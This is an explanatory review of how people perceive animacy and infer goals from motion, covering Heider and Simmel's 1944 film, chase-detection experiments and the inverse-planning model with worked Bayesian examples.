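# Inferring goals and intentions from observed motion: inverse planning and the perception of animacy

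## Moving shapes that seem to have goals

Animacy perception is the impression that something moves itself, as an animal or a person does. Motion alone can produce this impression. People who watch plain geometric shapes move around a screen often report that one shape is chasing another, hiding from it or trying to get through a door. This raises the question of how observers infer a goal from a path. It also raises the question of whether things that appear to have goals, which now include some robots and computer programs, really have them.

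### The 1944 film

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed viewers a silent film about two and a half minutes long. To make it, they cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc from cardboard, laid them on a lit plate of translucent glass, and photographed them frame by frame, moving each figure slightly between exposures. The only other object was a rectangle, which they called the house, with a section that opened and closed like a door.

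The large triangle goes into the house and shuts the door. The small triangle and the disc appear outside. The large triangle comes out, and the two triangles fight while the disc goes into the house. The large triangle then goes back in, shuts the door and follows the disc from corner to corner. The small triangle opens the door, the disc comes out, and the two of them close the door behind them. They circle each other outside while the large triangle fails to open the door. It eventually gets out and follows them twice around the house. After they leave, it strikes the walls until the walls break. Words such as "fight" already interpret the motion. Heider and Simmel used a few of them in their own summary because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to understand.

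Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice. The 34 viewers in the first group were told only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described animate beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. All 33 reported that the triangles fight, that the large triangle tries to get out of the house, and that it chases the other two shapes. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

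This group provides the best evidence that people see the shapes as animate without being told to. The 36 viewers in the second group were told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, so their answers are evidence only of which persons and actions they saw. They agreed closely on these. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Half explained the fight as two men quarrelling over a woman.

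A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, again with instructions to see the shapes as persons. All but two did so, but their stories varied widely. One viewer saw a prisoner and his executioner, another a married couple arguing over a child. Reversal also changed which shape seemed to hit the other. In the forward film, the large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops just as the small one starts to move, so the large triangle seems to strike it. In the reversed film, the small triangle seems to strike the large one. Whichever way the film ran, viewers always saw the shapes move the door, not the door move the shapes. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, in which the shapes move about alone and the door moves only when a shape touches it. They argued that viewers would have seen the door push the triangle if the door had moved about by itself and the triangle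 never had.

Later descriptions of the experiment sometimes go further than its results. *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) says that observers "almost inevitably" interpret the shapes as rational agents with intentions, desires and beliefs. The 1944 counts support the claim that viewers saw agents that wanted things. But Heider and Simmel did not count mentions of beliefs, and 15 of the 34 viewers who were free to describe the film as they liked told no connected story. The effect is not limited to that film. Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, describe newer animations by Ratajska and colleagues that use other kinds of shape and convey many plots besides conflict in 13 to 23 seconds.

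The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte used even simpler displays. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023) describes one in which a rectangle stretched and contracted as it advanced. Without prompting, observers described an animal crawling. In another display, a square, A, moves up to a second square, B, and B moves off. When B leaves at once, A appears to have knocked it away, an impression Michotte called launching. The impression weakens as the delay before B moves increases, and it disappears once the delay exceeds about 140 milliseconds. When B leaves about twice as fast as A arrived, A seems only to set B off, and B sometimes appears to move under its own power. Michotte called this triggering. In later experiments, B started before A touched it and moved much faster than A, and observers said that B was running away.

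### Animate, alive, sentient

Neither motion nor unpredictability is enough to make a thing look animate. In *Perceiving Agency*, Westfall notes that a moving model train does not look animate, and that a plastic bag moving unpredictably in a strong wind usually doesn't either, but that a pedestrian does even if one could predict every step.

Plants are alive but do not generally look animate, and robots can look animate without being alive. Westfall allows two exceptions among plants, the Venus flytrap and plants growing in time-lapse film, where the shoots seem to explore. Both fit the idea that observers respond to how something moves rather than to whether it is alive. Some writers nevertheless equate animacy with life. Parovel, for example, defines it as the character of "being alive".

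Westfall argues that people probably have two separate distinctions in mind, an early one between animate and inanimate things and a later one between living and non-living things. Infants already treat the motion of animate and inanimate things differently, while preschool children still deny that plants are alive. If the animate–inanimate distinction were just an early version of the other, with mistakes about plants, it should fade as people learn biology. But it persists, and under time pressure even biology professors tend to class plants as not alive and moving artefacts as alive.

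Being animate is also different from being sentient, which means being able to feel anything, such as pain or pleasure. A cardboard disc that darts into a corner makes an animate movement without feeling anything, while a person lying awake and motionless feels a good deal but makes no such movement. Westfall notes that people often see a thing as animate without attributing any mental state to it.

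### Agents, goals, desires and intentions

An agent is something that observes its surroundings and acts on them to bring about particular states of the world, called its goals. Agency depends on what a thing is and does, while animacy is how it looks. Westfall argues that when we see a thing as animate, we see it as an agent. If so, the look of the cardboard triangles is an illusion of agency.

Desires and intentions are harder to tell apart by watching. Suppose the small triangle outside the closed door were a person whose goal was to get the door open. He may want the disc to get out, and he may also want to stay well away from the large triangle. These are desires, or states of wanting some outcome, and a person can have several that conflict and act on none of them. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009)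 argues that an intention is more than the strongest desire, and gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book, so that no movement reveals the intention. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory (Bratman, 1987), intentions are elements of partial plans, which shape a person's later decisions.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (2003) describes as "the power of minds to be about, to represent, or to stand for" things. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather, even though it involves no intention to do anything. But vision scientists use "perceived intentionality" to mean that a shape looks as if it had intentions.

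### One path, many goals

Heider and Simmel's results showed the central difficulty of inferring goals from motion, which is that the same movement can fit different motives. Of the 14 viewers in the first group who gave a cause for the disc going into the house during the fight, 11 said that it was hiding or running for shelter, two that the large triangle pushed it in, and one that it did not want to be with the large triangle. A person might also go into a house to look for something. Heider and Simmel concluded that "we cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves", and that viewers infer it from what the other figures do and from the events before and after.

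Later events can also affect how viewers explain a movement. When the large triangle also enters the house, all nine viewers who gave a cause said that it was going after the disc. Heider and Simmel suspected that the viewers got this from the next scene, in which the triangle chases the disc around.

The same ambiguity arises when two figures move one behind the other, because the one behind may be chasing or following. Heider and Simmel gave the example of two animals running through high grass. We see a chase if a dog runs behind a rabbit, but a leader and a follower if a small rabbit runs behind a big one. Viewers of their reversed film interpreted a single scene in both ways. The small triangle and the disc now moved behind the large triangle, and five viewers saw it leading them while four saw them chasing it. Those who saw a chase took the large triangle for a coward, a timid or cautious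 character, or a wrongdoer, while those who saw it leading generally took it for a bully, a schemer or a man of business.

The same motion can fit more than one goal, so an observer has to add something to what they see to infer which goal is being pursued. For example, a dot moves on a grid, one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Goal A is four squares east of the starting square, and goal B is four squares east and three north. The dot takes two steps east. The shortest route to A takes four steps, so two remain. The shortest routes to B take seven, so five remain. The path fits both goals because both steps brought the dot closer to each of them.

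To favour one goal, the observer must assume something about how the dot chooses its steps. Suppose it always takes a shortest route and picks at random when there are several. Only one shortest route leads to A, and it begins with two steps east. Thirty-five lead to B, of which 10 begin that way. The path therefore has a probability of 1 if the dot is heading for A and 10/35, or about 0.29, if it is heading for B, which favours A by 3.5 to 1. Now suppose the dot always goes as far east as it needs to before turning north. The path then has a probability of 1 under either goal, so it doesn't help the observer tell A from B. A wall along the north side of the starting square and the next three squares to the east has the same effect without this habit, because every shortest route to B must then begin with four steps east. If the observer stops assuming that the dot takes short routes, even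 a goal far to the west remains possible.

Ordinary vision poses the same kind of problem. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, point out that infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could produce the same flat image, so seeing depth requires something the image does not contain. Inferring goals likewise requires assumptions about what agents can do, what stands in their way, and how sensibly they pursue what they want.

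### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about how observers come to see a goal in a shape's motion. According to the cue-detection view, the visual system responds directly to certain patterns of motion, so that people see one shape chase another "spontaneously and even irresistibly", in the words of *Chasing the supernatural* (Bai, Weisman and colleagues, 2025). According to the inverse-planning view, observers have a model of how agents plan, and they infer the goal that best explains the steps they saw. In this model, each possible goal has its own value function, which gives the total reward that an agent pursuing that goal can expect from each position. According to the learned-patterns view, observers have learned from experience to recognise kinds of behaviour from the look of the motion, without working out anybody's plan.

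The 1944 experiment cannot show which of these views is right, because Heider and Simmel used "perception" for every cognitive process that follows stimulation of the senses, including both seeing a chase and inferring one. The views are also partly compatible. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2019) proposes a model in which a parallel search across the display for goal-directed movement works together with a selective process that infers intent.

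The other dispute is about whether machines have intentions when people attribute intentions to them, as they do to the triangles. Interpretationism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that a machine has intentions if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well. On the inner-state view, an intention is a state inside the agent that guides what it does, so a machine without such a state has no intentions, however well attributing them predicts its behaviour. On the projection view, the intention exists only in the observer's description of the machine, as it did with the cardboard triangles.

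## The view that animacy is detected from motion cues

On the cue-detection view, people see that a shape is animate in much the same way as they see that an object is solid. The vision scientists Brian Scholl and Tao Gao are its main defenders, and experiments by Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman supplied much of the early evidence. The view rests on a comparison with other cases in which people see more than the image contains. When a bent wire turns in front of a lamp, people watching its flat shadow see a three-dimensional object rotating. The visual system recovers the depth by assuming that the moving parts belong to one rigid object. Viewers do not choose this assumption, and they still see depth after being told that the shadow is flat. Scholl and his colleagues argue that the visual system makes similar assumptions about what causes motion, so that certain paths of motion make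 a shape look alive before the viewer has thought about it.

If animacy is detected from motion cues, the impression should come quickly and be hard to suppress, and small changes to the display should matter more than what the viewer believes. Michotte's launching displays, in which one square seems to knock another away, largely fit this description. Morris and Peng found that American and Chinese observers saw these displays similarly, even though the two groups differed greatly in how they explained the causes of events. But in several studies, only 65 to 85 per cent of observers reported launching the first time they saw the display, and practice changed how often they reported it.

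### Changes of speed and direction

In *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) showed people one small shape crossing an empty field. Halfway along, the shape changed speed and direction at the same moment, then continued in a straight line. Participants treated the shapes as particles under a microscope and rated each from 1, "definitely not alive", to 7, "definitely alive". The ratings rose with the size of the speed change and the sharpness of the turn. A rectangle looked more alive if its long axis stayed in line with its direction of travel, as an animal's body usually does. Viewers often said that the shape was heading for a target somewhere outside the display.

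The usual explanation is that an object with no energy source of its own cannot speed up or turn unless something acts on it. When a dot speeds up or turns in an empty field, the cause seems to lie inside the dot. Parovel describes several other cues that fit this explanation. A dot that crosses a surface at a constant high speed tends to look animate, perhaps because friction would have slowed an inanimate object. This happens even when the dot only appears to move faster. Viewers also judge rising dots to be animate more often than dots falling at the same speed.

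Bouncing allows a more exact version of the idea. A ball's coefficient of restitution, e, is its speed just after it hits the floor divided by its speed just before. Without air resistance, a dropped ball rises to e² times the height it fell from, so a ball with an e of 0.8 returns to 64 per cent of that height. A passive ball on a fixed floor cannot have an e above 1, because it would have to gain energy from the impact. In the experiments that Parovel reviews, a disc moved down and up the screen as if it had a particular coefficient of restitution. People saw it bounce at some values and jump at others. The impression of jumping was strongest when the disc clearly gained energy and did so over several cycles.

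These cues are not reliable signs of an animal. Wind can make a leaf swerve, and some researchers think self-propelled motion is too ambiguous to separate animate things from inanimate ones. This is compatible with the cue-detection view, which is about how the impression of animacy arises. We would expect a process that relied on a few easily detected cues to make mistakes, and the visual system's assumption that objects are rigid is also sometimes false.

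### When a collision explains the turn

The same path can look more or less animate depending on what is near it. In *Motion, context and animacy*, Tremoulet and Feldman (2001) added a rectangle to 750-millisecond displays in which a circle changed velocity once. In one condition, the circle changed velocity on reaching the rectangle and left along the path that Newton's laws predict for a bounce. In another, it also turned on contact but left along a different path. Viewers tended not to see animate motion in either case. In a third condition, the circle turned in open space and then travelled straight towards the rectangle, and viewers tended to rate it as highly animate.

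Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) varied the surroundings more systematically in three later experiments, reported in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*. The first added a stationary dot. Ratings rose when the dot was in certain places, such as on the moving object's path, apparently because the object seemed to be reacting to it. The second used a stationary rectangle, or "paddle", and ratings fell when the object hit it in a way that seemed to account for the object's motion. Ratings also fell in the third, where the paddle moved and seemed to have knocked the object onto its new course.

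Tremoulet and Feldman concluded that seeing an object as animate involves, and may even require, attributing at least some minimal mental capacity to it. They had already written in 2001 that the impression of animacy depends partly on "a judgment by the observer as to the causes of motion". This view is hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of cue detection, in which the visual system measures only the path of a single object.

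But the view survives if it allows a less simple cue, such as whether an object is touching something when it turns. Viewers can see contact, and the impression of launching also depends on its timing. The unnatural bounce in the 2001 experiment even favours such a cue. Viewers who worked out how a circle should rebound would have noticed that this one went the wrong way, and could have concluded that it was steering itself. Instead, contact was enough to prevent the impression of animacy, whether or not it could have produced the motion.

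### Chasing subtlety

All these experiments used ratings, which cannot show whether people see animacy or infer it. A participant who circles a 6 might have seen the dot as alive, or might have seen only that it swerved and reasoned that living things swerve. Participants can also tell from the question what the experimenter is interested in.

Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The psychophysics of chasing*, replaced ratings with tasks that people could get right or wrong. In their displays, one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", among other discs that moved haphazardly. All the discs looked alike, so viewers could identify the wolf only by its motion. They had to report whether the display contained a chase.

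The experimenters varied how directly the wolf pursued the sheep by changing what they called chasing subtlety, which is the largest angle by which the wolf's heading may deviate from the straight line to the sheep. At a subtlety of 0 degrees, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep's current position, like a heat-seeking missile. At 30 degrees, it can take any heading up to 30 degrees to either side of that line. At 180 degrees, it can move in any direction and is no longer chasing the sheep.

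Viewers detected chases well when the subtlety was 0 or 30 degrees. They did badly at 60 degrees and above, even though the wolf was still effectively pursuing the sheep. One measure of how effectively is the speed at which the wolf approaches the sheep's current position, which is its full speed multiplied by the cosine of its deviation from the straight line to the sheep. If the program picks headings evenly from the permitted range, this cosine averages sin(s)/s, where s is the subtlety in radians.

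| Chasing subtlety | Average share of the wolf's speed that brings it closer |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 95% |
| 60° | 83% |
| 90° | 64% |
| 180° | 0% |

A wolf with a subtlety of 60 degrees therefore keeps about five-sixths of its approach speed and never heads away from the sheep's current position. Detection drops sharply even though approach speed falls gradually, which suggests that viewers respond to a narrow range of pursuit patterns and not to the overall statistical relation between the two paths.

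In another task, participants controlled the sheep and had to avoid the wolf, which again looked the same as the other discs. They usually escaped a heat-seeking wolf because they could tell which disc it was. They also tended to escape very indirect wolves, which were poor at catching anything. Moderately indirect wolves caught them most often because they approached efficiently without appearing to chase. Gao, Newman and Scholl used the term "stalking" for pursuit that people cannot readily see.

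Gao and Scholl (2011), in *Chasing vs. stalking*, used the same kind of game but interrupted the wolf's chase with short periods in which it did not head for the sheep. Participants found this wolf harder to avoid than one that chased continuously, although it spent less time chasing them. A careful observer would have noticed the same disc repeatedly coming back towards the sheep, but the participants seem to have needed a steadier pattern.

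### Seeing or judging

These tasks deal with part of the objection to ratings. Participants in the game had good reason to find the wolf by any means, including deliberate reasoning, and their results did not depend on what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. But poor performance at 60 degrees does not prove that detecting a chase is a visual process. Deliberate judgement also becomes harder as the evidence gets less clear, so a person who relied entirely on it might fail at about the same point.

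The wolfpack effect is better evidence because the impression of pursuit makes people perform worse. In *The wolfpack effect*, Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) showed people several darts that moved randomly but always pointed at a moving disc. The darts seemed to be hunting the disc together, even though they were not approaching it. Discs with "eyes" that faced the target had the same effect. When the display also contained a real pursuer, people were worse at detecting it if the darts pointed at its target.

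In a further task, participants moved a disc around a screen divided into quarters. The darts in two of the quarters pointed at the disc, and those in the other two pointed at right angles to it. Participants tended to avoid the quarters where the darts pointed at their disc, though these darts were no more likely to touch it. If the impression of being hunted were a considered judgement, participants should have been able to ignore it when it didn't help them. They may still have been judging, but quickly and badly. The experiment also shows that the path is not the only cue, since the darts' paths were random and only their orientation suggested pursuit.

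Another argument is that viewers see chasing between whole objects but not between parts of objects. In *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016) showed viewers a wolf disc chasing a sheep disc among distractors, with lines joining some of the discs. In one condition, the lines joined only distractors to each other. In the other, the wolf and the sheep were each joined to a different distractor, so that each became one end of a dumbbell shape. Viewers were then much less likely to describe the display in terms of mental states, and much worse at telling a real chase from a control display in which the wolf headed for the mirror image of the sheep's position. They could not see a chase even when the wolf was the end of a line and the sheep was a whole object.

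The lines did not hide the discs or alter the relation between their paths, so everything needed to tell who was chasing whom was still on the screen. The result fits a visual process that first divides the scene into objects and then looks for chases among them. But the viewers may have missed the chase simply because they lost track of the discs. Scholl, Pylyshyn and Feldman had found in 2001 that people are poor at tracking one end of a moving line. On this simpler explanation, the result is about attention to objects in general and only indirectly about animacy.

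Parovel favours the perceptual account, partly because animacy affects other visual processes, including visual memory and the estimation of speed. She also describes the opposing view, that observers recognise an event by drawing on schemas and expectations stored in long-term memory. Infants' early interest in discs that chase each other makes it less likely that the impression depends on years of learning. But an experienced adult might apply a learned schema so quickly that it feels like seeing, so neither speed nor a sense of immediacy can show where the schema came from.

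### Searching for a chase

If the visual system detected chases the way it detects colour, a chase should stand out among other moving objects. A single red disc among green ones "pops out", meaning that people find it about as fast among twenty discs as among five. When people have to examine items one at a time or in small groups, each extra item adds to the search time. Psychologists call this added time per item the search slope.

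Meyerhoff, Huff and Schwan (2013), in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, found that chases do not pop out. People detected a chase more slowly and less accurately as the number of discs increased, even when the experimenters varied only how many of the discs people had to attend to. In another experiment, search slopes were twice as large for chases as for two discs of the same colour. The researchers concluded that people find a chase through "an effortful visual search" of one subset of the discs after another.

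This counts against the strongest claims about automatic detection. Viewers do not automatically notice a chase somewhere on the screen, and the 1944 film was unusually easy because it had only three moving shapes. But a process can need attention and still be visual. Finding two discs of the same colour also took longer when there were more discs, and this is not taken to show that people infer colours instead of seeing them. Both tasks require the viewer to compare one disc with another. With 5 discs, there are 20 ways to choose a wolf and a sheep, and with 10 there are 90. Supporters of the cue-detection view can therefore make the weaker claim that people see a chase once they attend to the right pair of discs.

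In *Pursuit tracks chase*, Šimkovic and Träuble recorded the eye movements of four people searching for two chasing rings among twelve others. The four mostly searched for two rings moving one behind the other in the same direction, a fairly constant distance apart. They looked first at crowded parts of the screen and then followed the rings there with their eyes. Šimkovic and Träuble argued that people start with some idea of what a chase might look like and learn from feedback which patterns to look for, rather than comparing what they see with one ready-made template. This is closer to the learned-patterns view than to a fixed detector, though four people are too few to show how widely it holds.

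Recent computer models of chase detection take into account the need for attention. Kon and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly and accurately people reported whether a display contained a chase, while varying the number of objects, and developed an attention-based model that made specific predictions about both measures. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task*, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a further experiment with the same task that also varies chasing subtlety. Varying both could help to separate two ways of missing a chase, since extra objects make a viewer less likely to attend to the wolf and the sheep in time, while greater subtlety makes the chase harder to recognise even when the viewer is watching the right pair.

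A model of this kind also has to track the objects for a while to tell a pursuer, which tries to close the gap, from a follower, which tries to keep some distance. The 2019 model by Gao, Baker and colleagues also limits how much of the display it can process at once, but it infers intentions with Bayes' rule. A limit on attention is therefore compatible with both detecting cues and reasoning about goals.

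### Pursuit that is not heat-seeking

In most of these experiments, the wolf runs towards the sheep's current position, with some random deviation. Real predators and people may also run to where the prey is going to be, or cut off its escape. A detector tuned to direct approach might miss these kinds of pursuit, and the experiments described so far would not reveal the failure.

Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, showed people recordings of a wolf disc chasing a sheep disc among distractors, and varied how the wolf chased. In some recordings, a person had controlled the wolf. Viewers could identify the chaser under every method as long as the wolf and the sheep were both visible. They did best when the wolf chased directly and worst when a person had controlled it.

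The cue-detection view predicts the advantage of direct pursuit. This advantage is harder to explain if people recognise a chase by understanding what the chaser is trying to do, because human pursuit should then be the easiest kind to understand. However, viewers also recognised chases that were not heat-seeking, so direct approach cannot be the only cue. Defenders of cue detection can add others, such as a narrowing gap or a turn that follows the sheep's turn. But each addition brings the list closer to a description of what an agent would do if it wanted to catch something, which observers could also work out from the goal itself.

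## The view that observers infer goals by reversing a plan

On the inverse-planning view, an observer infers an agent's goal by asking which goal would have made the observed movements likely. An observer who knows how the agent would move to reach each goal, given the walls and distances in front of it, needs no separate cue for each kind of behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a model that gives each possible goal a probability at any point along a path.

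Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its actions, reversing the process by which a planner chooses actions to reach a goal. Baker and colleagues compare this with vision, which people often describe as "inverse graphics" because the visual system has to recover a scene from an image, while a graphics program computes the image from the scene. Both tasks require assumptions, and the main one for inferring goals is the rationality principle, the expectation that an agent takes an efficient path to its goal, given its surroundings. Baker and colleagues borrow this principle from Dennett and from György Gergely and Gergely Csibra's experiments with infants.

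### The maze as a decision problem

The mazes in the 2009 study were grids, typically 17 squares wide and 9 high. In most of them, three letters marked the possible goals, and a wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. The model treats such a maze as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is a standard way of describing a series of choices. An MDP specifies:

- the states, s, that the agent and its surroundings can be in;
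- the actions, a, open to the agent in each state;
- the transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward, r(s,a), which is negative when a step is costly.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

In the maze, the state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the goals. The agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares not blocked by a wall, and its moves always succeed. A step north, south, east or west costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2, its length. Staying put also costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. Costs stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the plan with the lowest total cost is a shortest path.

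The same description covers problems other than mazes. In Baker and colleagues' example of golf, the state includes the ball's position and the score, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot costs 1. Golf also shows why an MDP needs transition probabilities, since a player cannot be sure where the ball will land.

### A map of values for each goal

To plan well, an agent has to know how good each square is as a place to be, given where it wants to go. The value function, written V_g(s) for goal g and state s, gives this number as the total reward still to come. In the maze all rewards are costs, so V_g(s) is minus the cost still to pay. A second function, Q_g(s,a), gives the total after the agent first takes action a. For an agent that always acts for the best, the two are linked by the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

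Q_g(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V_g(s′)

V_g(s) = the largest Q_g(s,a) over all actions a

The sum runs over every state s′ that the action might lead to. Because moves in the maze always succeed, the sum reduces to the value of the square the agent steps onto. The value of a square is then the reward for the best next step plus the value of the square where that step ends.

Each square's value depends on the values of other squares, so the calculation works backwards from the goal, which has a value of 0. A square directly beside the goal has a value of −1, and one diagonal to it has a value of −1.41. The calculation then continues outwards, square by square. In practice, a computer uses a method called value iteration, which starts with a guess for every square and applies the equation to all of them repeatedly until the values stop changing.

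Take the dot from the earlier example, with goal A four squares east of the start and goal B four squares east and three north. If the dot can also move diagonally and there are no walls, the squares along its row have these values:

| Square | V_A | V_B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −4 | −5.24 |
| 1 east | −3 | −4.24 |
| 2 east | −2 | −3.83 |
| 3 east | −1 | −3.41 |
| 4 east (goal A) | 0 | −3 |

Both steps east have length 1. The first raises V_A and V_B by 1, so it lies on a shortest path to either goal. The second also raises V_A by 1 but raises V_B by only 0.41. It would make the dot's path to B 0.59 longer than necessary, so it is evidence that the dot is heading for A.

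The agent's value function is latent, which means an observer can't see it and has to infer it from what they can see. They see the agent's path but not the value of each square in the maze. Each candidate goal corresponds to a different set of values for the same squares, and an agent tends to move towards squares with higher values under its own goal. The observer therefore infers the goal by inferring which set of values the agent is following.

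The maps are part of the observer's model. A good match between a path and map A shows only that the agent moves as if it were following the map's values, not that the agent contains the map. An insect following a scent that grows stronger towards A, or a person who had memorised the route, would take much the same path without computing what any square is worth.

### How reliably the agent chooses

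An observer who expected perfect planning would go wrong at the first misstep. A single wasted step has a probability of zero for an agent that always takes a shortest path, so it would rule out the correct goal for good. The model therefore assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the best action. It uses the softmax rule:

P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(βQ_g(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes exp(βQ) for every available action and divides each result by their sum. The higher the determinism parameter, β, the more strongly the agent favours the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at very high values the agent almost always takes the best one.

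With only two options, the probability of choosing one depends on β and the difference in cost between them. Suppose an agent has come to a wall with a gap in it. If its goal is A, the remaining cost is 8 going round the wall and 10 going through the gap. If its goal is B, the remaining cost is 10 going round and 6 going through. Going round lowers the cost of reaching A by 2, so at β = 1 an agent heading for A goes round with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Going round raises the cost of reaching B by 4, so an agent heading for B goes round with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.02.

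The size of β is meaningful only relative to the unit of cost. Doubling the cost of every step and halving β would leave the agent's choices unchanged.

The noise also affects the values. The first version of the model, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2006), computes the value of each square for an agent that will keep choosing by the softmax rule. V_g(s) is then the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, instead of the largest Q value. These values are slightly lower than those in the table above because a noisy agent wastes some steps.

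Softmax noise can represent influences that the observer cannot see, as well as mistakes by the agent. Economists who study series of choices, such as when to replace a machine, derive the same rule without assuming mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the agents in these models always pick the best option, but random influences that the researcher cannot see affect what each option is worth at the time. Averaging over these influences gives softmax probabilities. A dot that takes a detour may therefore have made a mistake, or it may have had a reason that the observer does not know.

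The rule does less well with some real mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that most models of this kind explain errors only as noise in single actions, and so miss errors in the plan or the goal. For example, someone who has forgotten that a corridor is blocked may walk ten steps down it. This is one mistake, but under the softmax rule, it counts as ten separate unlikely choices, so an observer using the rule would soon conclude that the person was going somewhere else.

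### From actions back to the goal

So far the model runs forwards, from a goal to the probability of each action. Bayes' rule reverses it:

P(g|actions) ∝ P(actions|g) P(g)

The prior, P(g), is the probability the observer gave to goal g before seeing the agent move. The likelihood, P(actions|g), is the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did. Multiplying the two for each goal and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions.

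At the wall, the agent goes round. If the observer began with equal priors and assumes that β = 1, the calculation for A is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.009. A's share of the total is 0.98. The same action is weaker evidence if the observer takes the agent to be less reliable:

| β | Chance of going round if the goal is A | Chance of going round if the goal is B | Probability of A after the agent goes round |
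|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | over 0.999 |

So β, which describes the agent, also controls how much the observer learns from each step. When the agent acts at random, its movements carry no information about its goal.

The inference also depends on the observer's prior. An observer who initially thought A one-quarter as likely as B would still favour A after seeing the agent go round, but with a probability of 0.92 at β = 1.

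Going around the wall is evidence about the goal only because the gap was open. If the gap were closed, the wall would force the same path under either goal, as it did for the dot on the grid, so the probability of A would stay at 0.50.

Over a longer path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps. This assumes that the agent's choices are independent of each other given the Q values, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states. Two steps that each favour A by 3 to 1 together favour it by 9 to 1. The inference therefore becomes more certain as a path unfolds, even when no single step provides much evidence.

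### Goals that change and goals with stages

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the other way. She may be behaving erratically on the way to her destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for the next place. Their three models correspond to these explanations and differ only in the prior, which specifies what kinds of goal the observer considers possible.

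M1 assumes that the agent has one goal and keeps it until it gets there. M1 can only explain a detour as noise, so an observer using it to interpret a winding path would have to assume a low β.

M2 allows the agent's goal to change, with probability γ after each action. When γ is 0, M2 is the same as M1. When γ is close to 1, only the latest actions help to infer the current goal, because that goal depends little on what the agent wanted earlier.

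The difference appears if the agent takes one more step after going round the wall. Suppose this step has a probability of 0.1 if the goal is A and 0.9 if it is B. Under M1, the observer multiplies 0.98 by 0.1 and 0.02 by 0.9, and A's probability falls only to 0.84, because the earlier evidence for A outweighs the one contrary step.

Under M2, the observer first has to allow for the chance that the agent has changed goals. With γ = 0.25 and each switch drawing a new goal at random from A and B, the probability that the agent wants A before the new step is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.86. The new step lowers it to 0.41, so B is now the more likely goal.

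M2 also lets the observer revise their view of the past. In the same example, the probability that the agent was heading for A when it went round the wall is still 0.92 after the contrary step. The most likely history, with a probability of 0.52, is that the agent was heading for A at that point and later switched to B. M1 cannot represent this history, because in M1 the agent has a single goal for the whole path.

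How much the probabilities change depends on how a switch is defined. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier conference paper, defined a switch as always leading to a different goal. Under that definition, with γ = 0.25, A's probability would fall to 0.24. The 2007 paper also used M3 for changing goals and M2 for subgoals, but this report follows the later usage, which reverses them.

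In M3, the agent keeps its final goal but has, with probability κ, a subgoal to visit on the way. When κ is 0, M3 is the same as M1. In the 2009 experiments, the subgoal could be any square in the maze, marked or not.

This makes M3 flexible enough to overfit. With enough subgoals, an observer could explain any path perfectly, since every bend could be a place the agent meant to visit. Bayes' rule limits this without any extra assumption, because a prior spread over many possible subgoals gives each one little probability.

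Suppose the observer already knows that the agent at the wall is going to B, and sees it go round. At β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.018 if the agent has no subgoal. If the agent first had to visit a certain square on the way round, the probability is close to 1, so this subgoal makes the choice up to 56 times more probable. But a grid of 17 by 9 squares has 153 places where a subgoal could be. If κ is 0.5 and all the squares are equally likely, having no subgoal is initially 153 times more probable than having one at that square. After one detour, having no subgoal is still nearly 3 times as probable. If the agent makes the same detour on a second trip to B, the subgoal at that square becomes about 20 times as probable as no subgoal. The observer would need fewer trips to infer the subgoal if the detour were longer, because noise would be even less likely to produce it.

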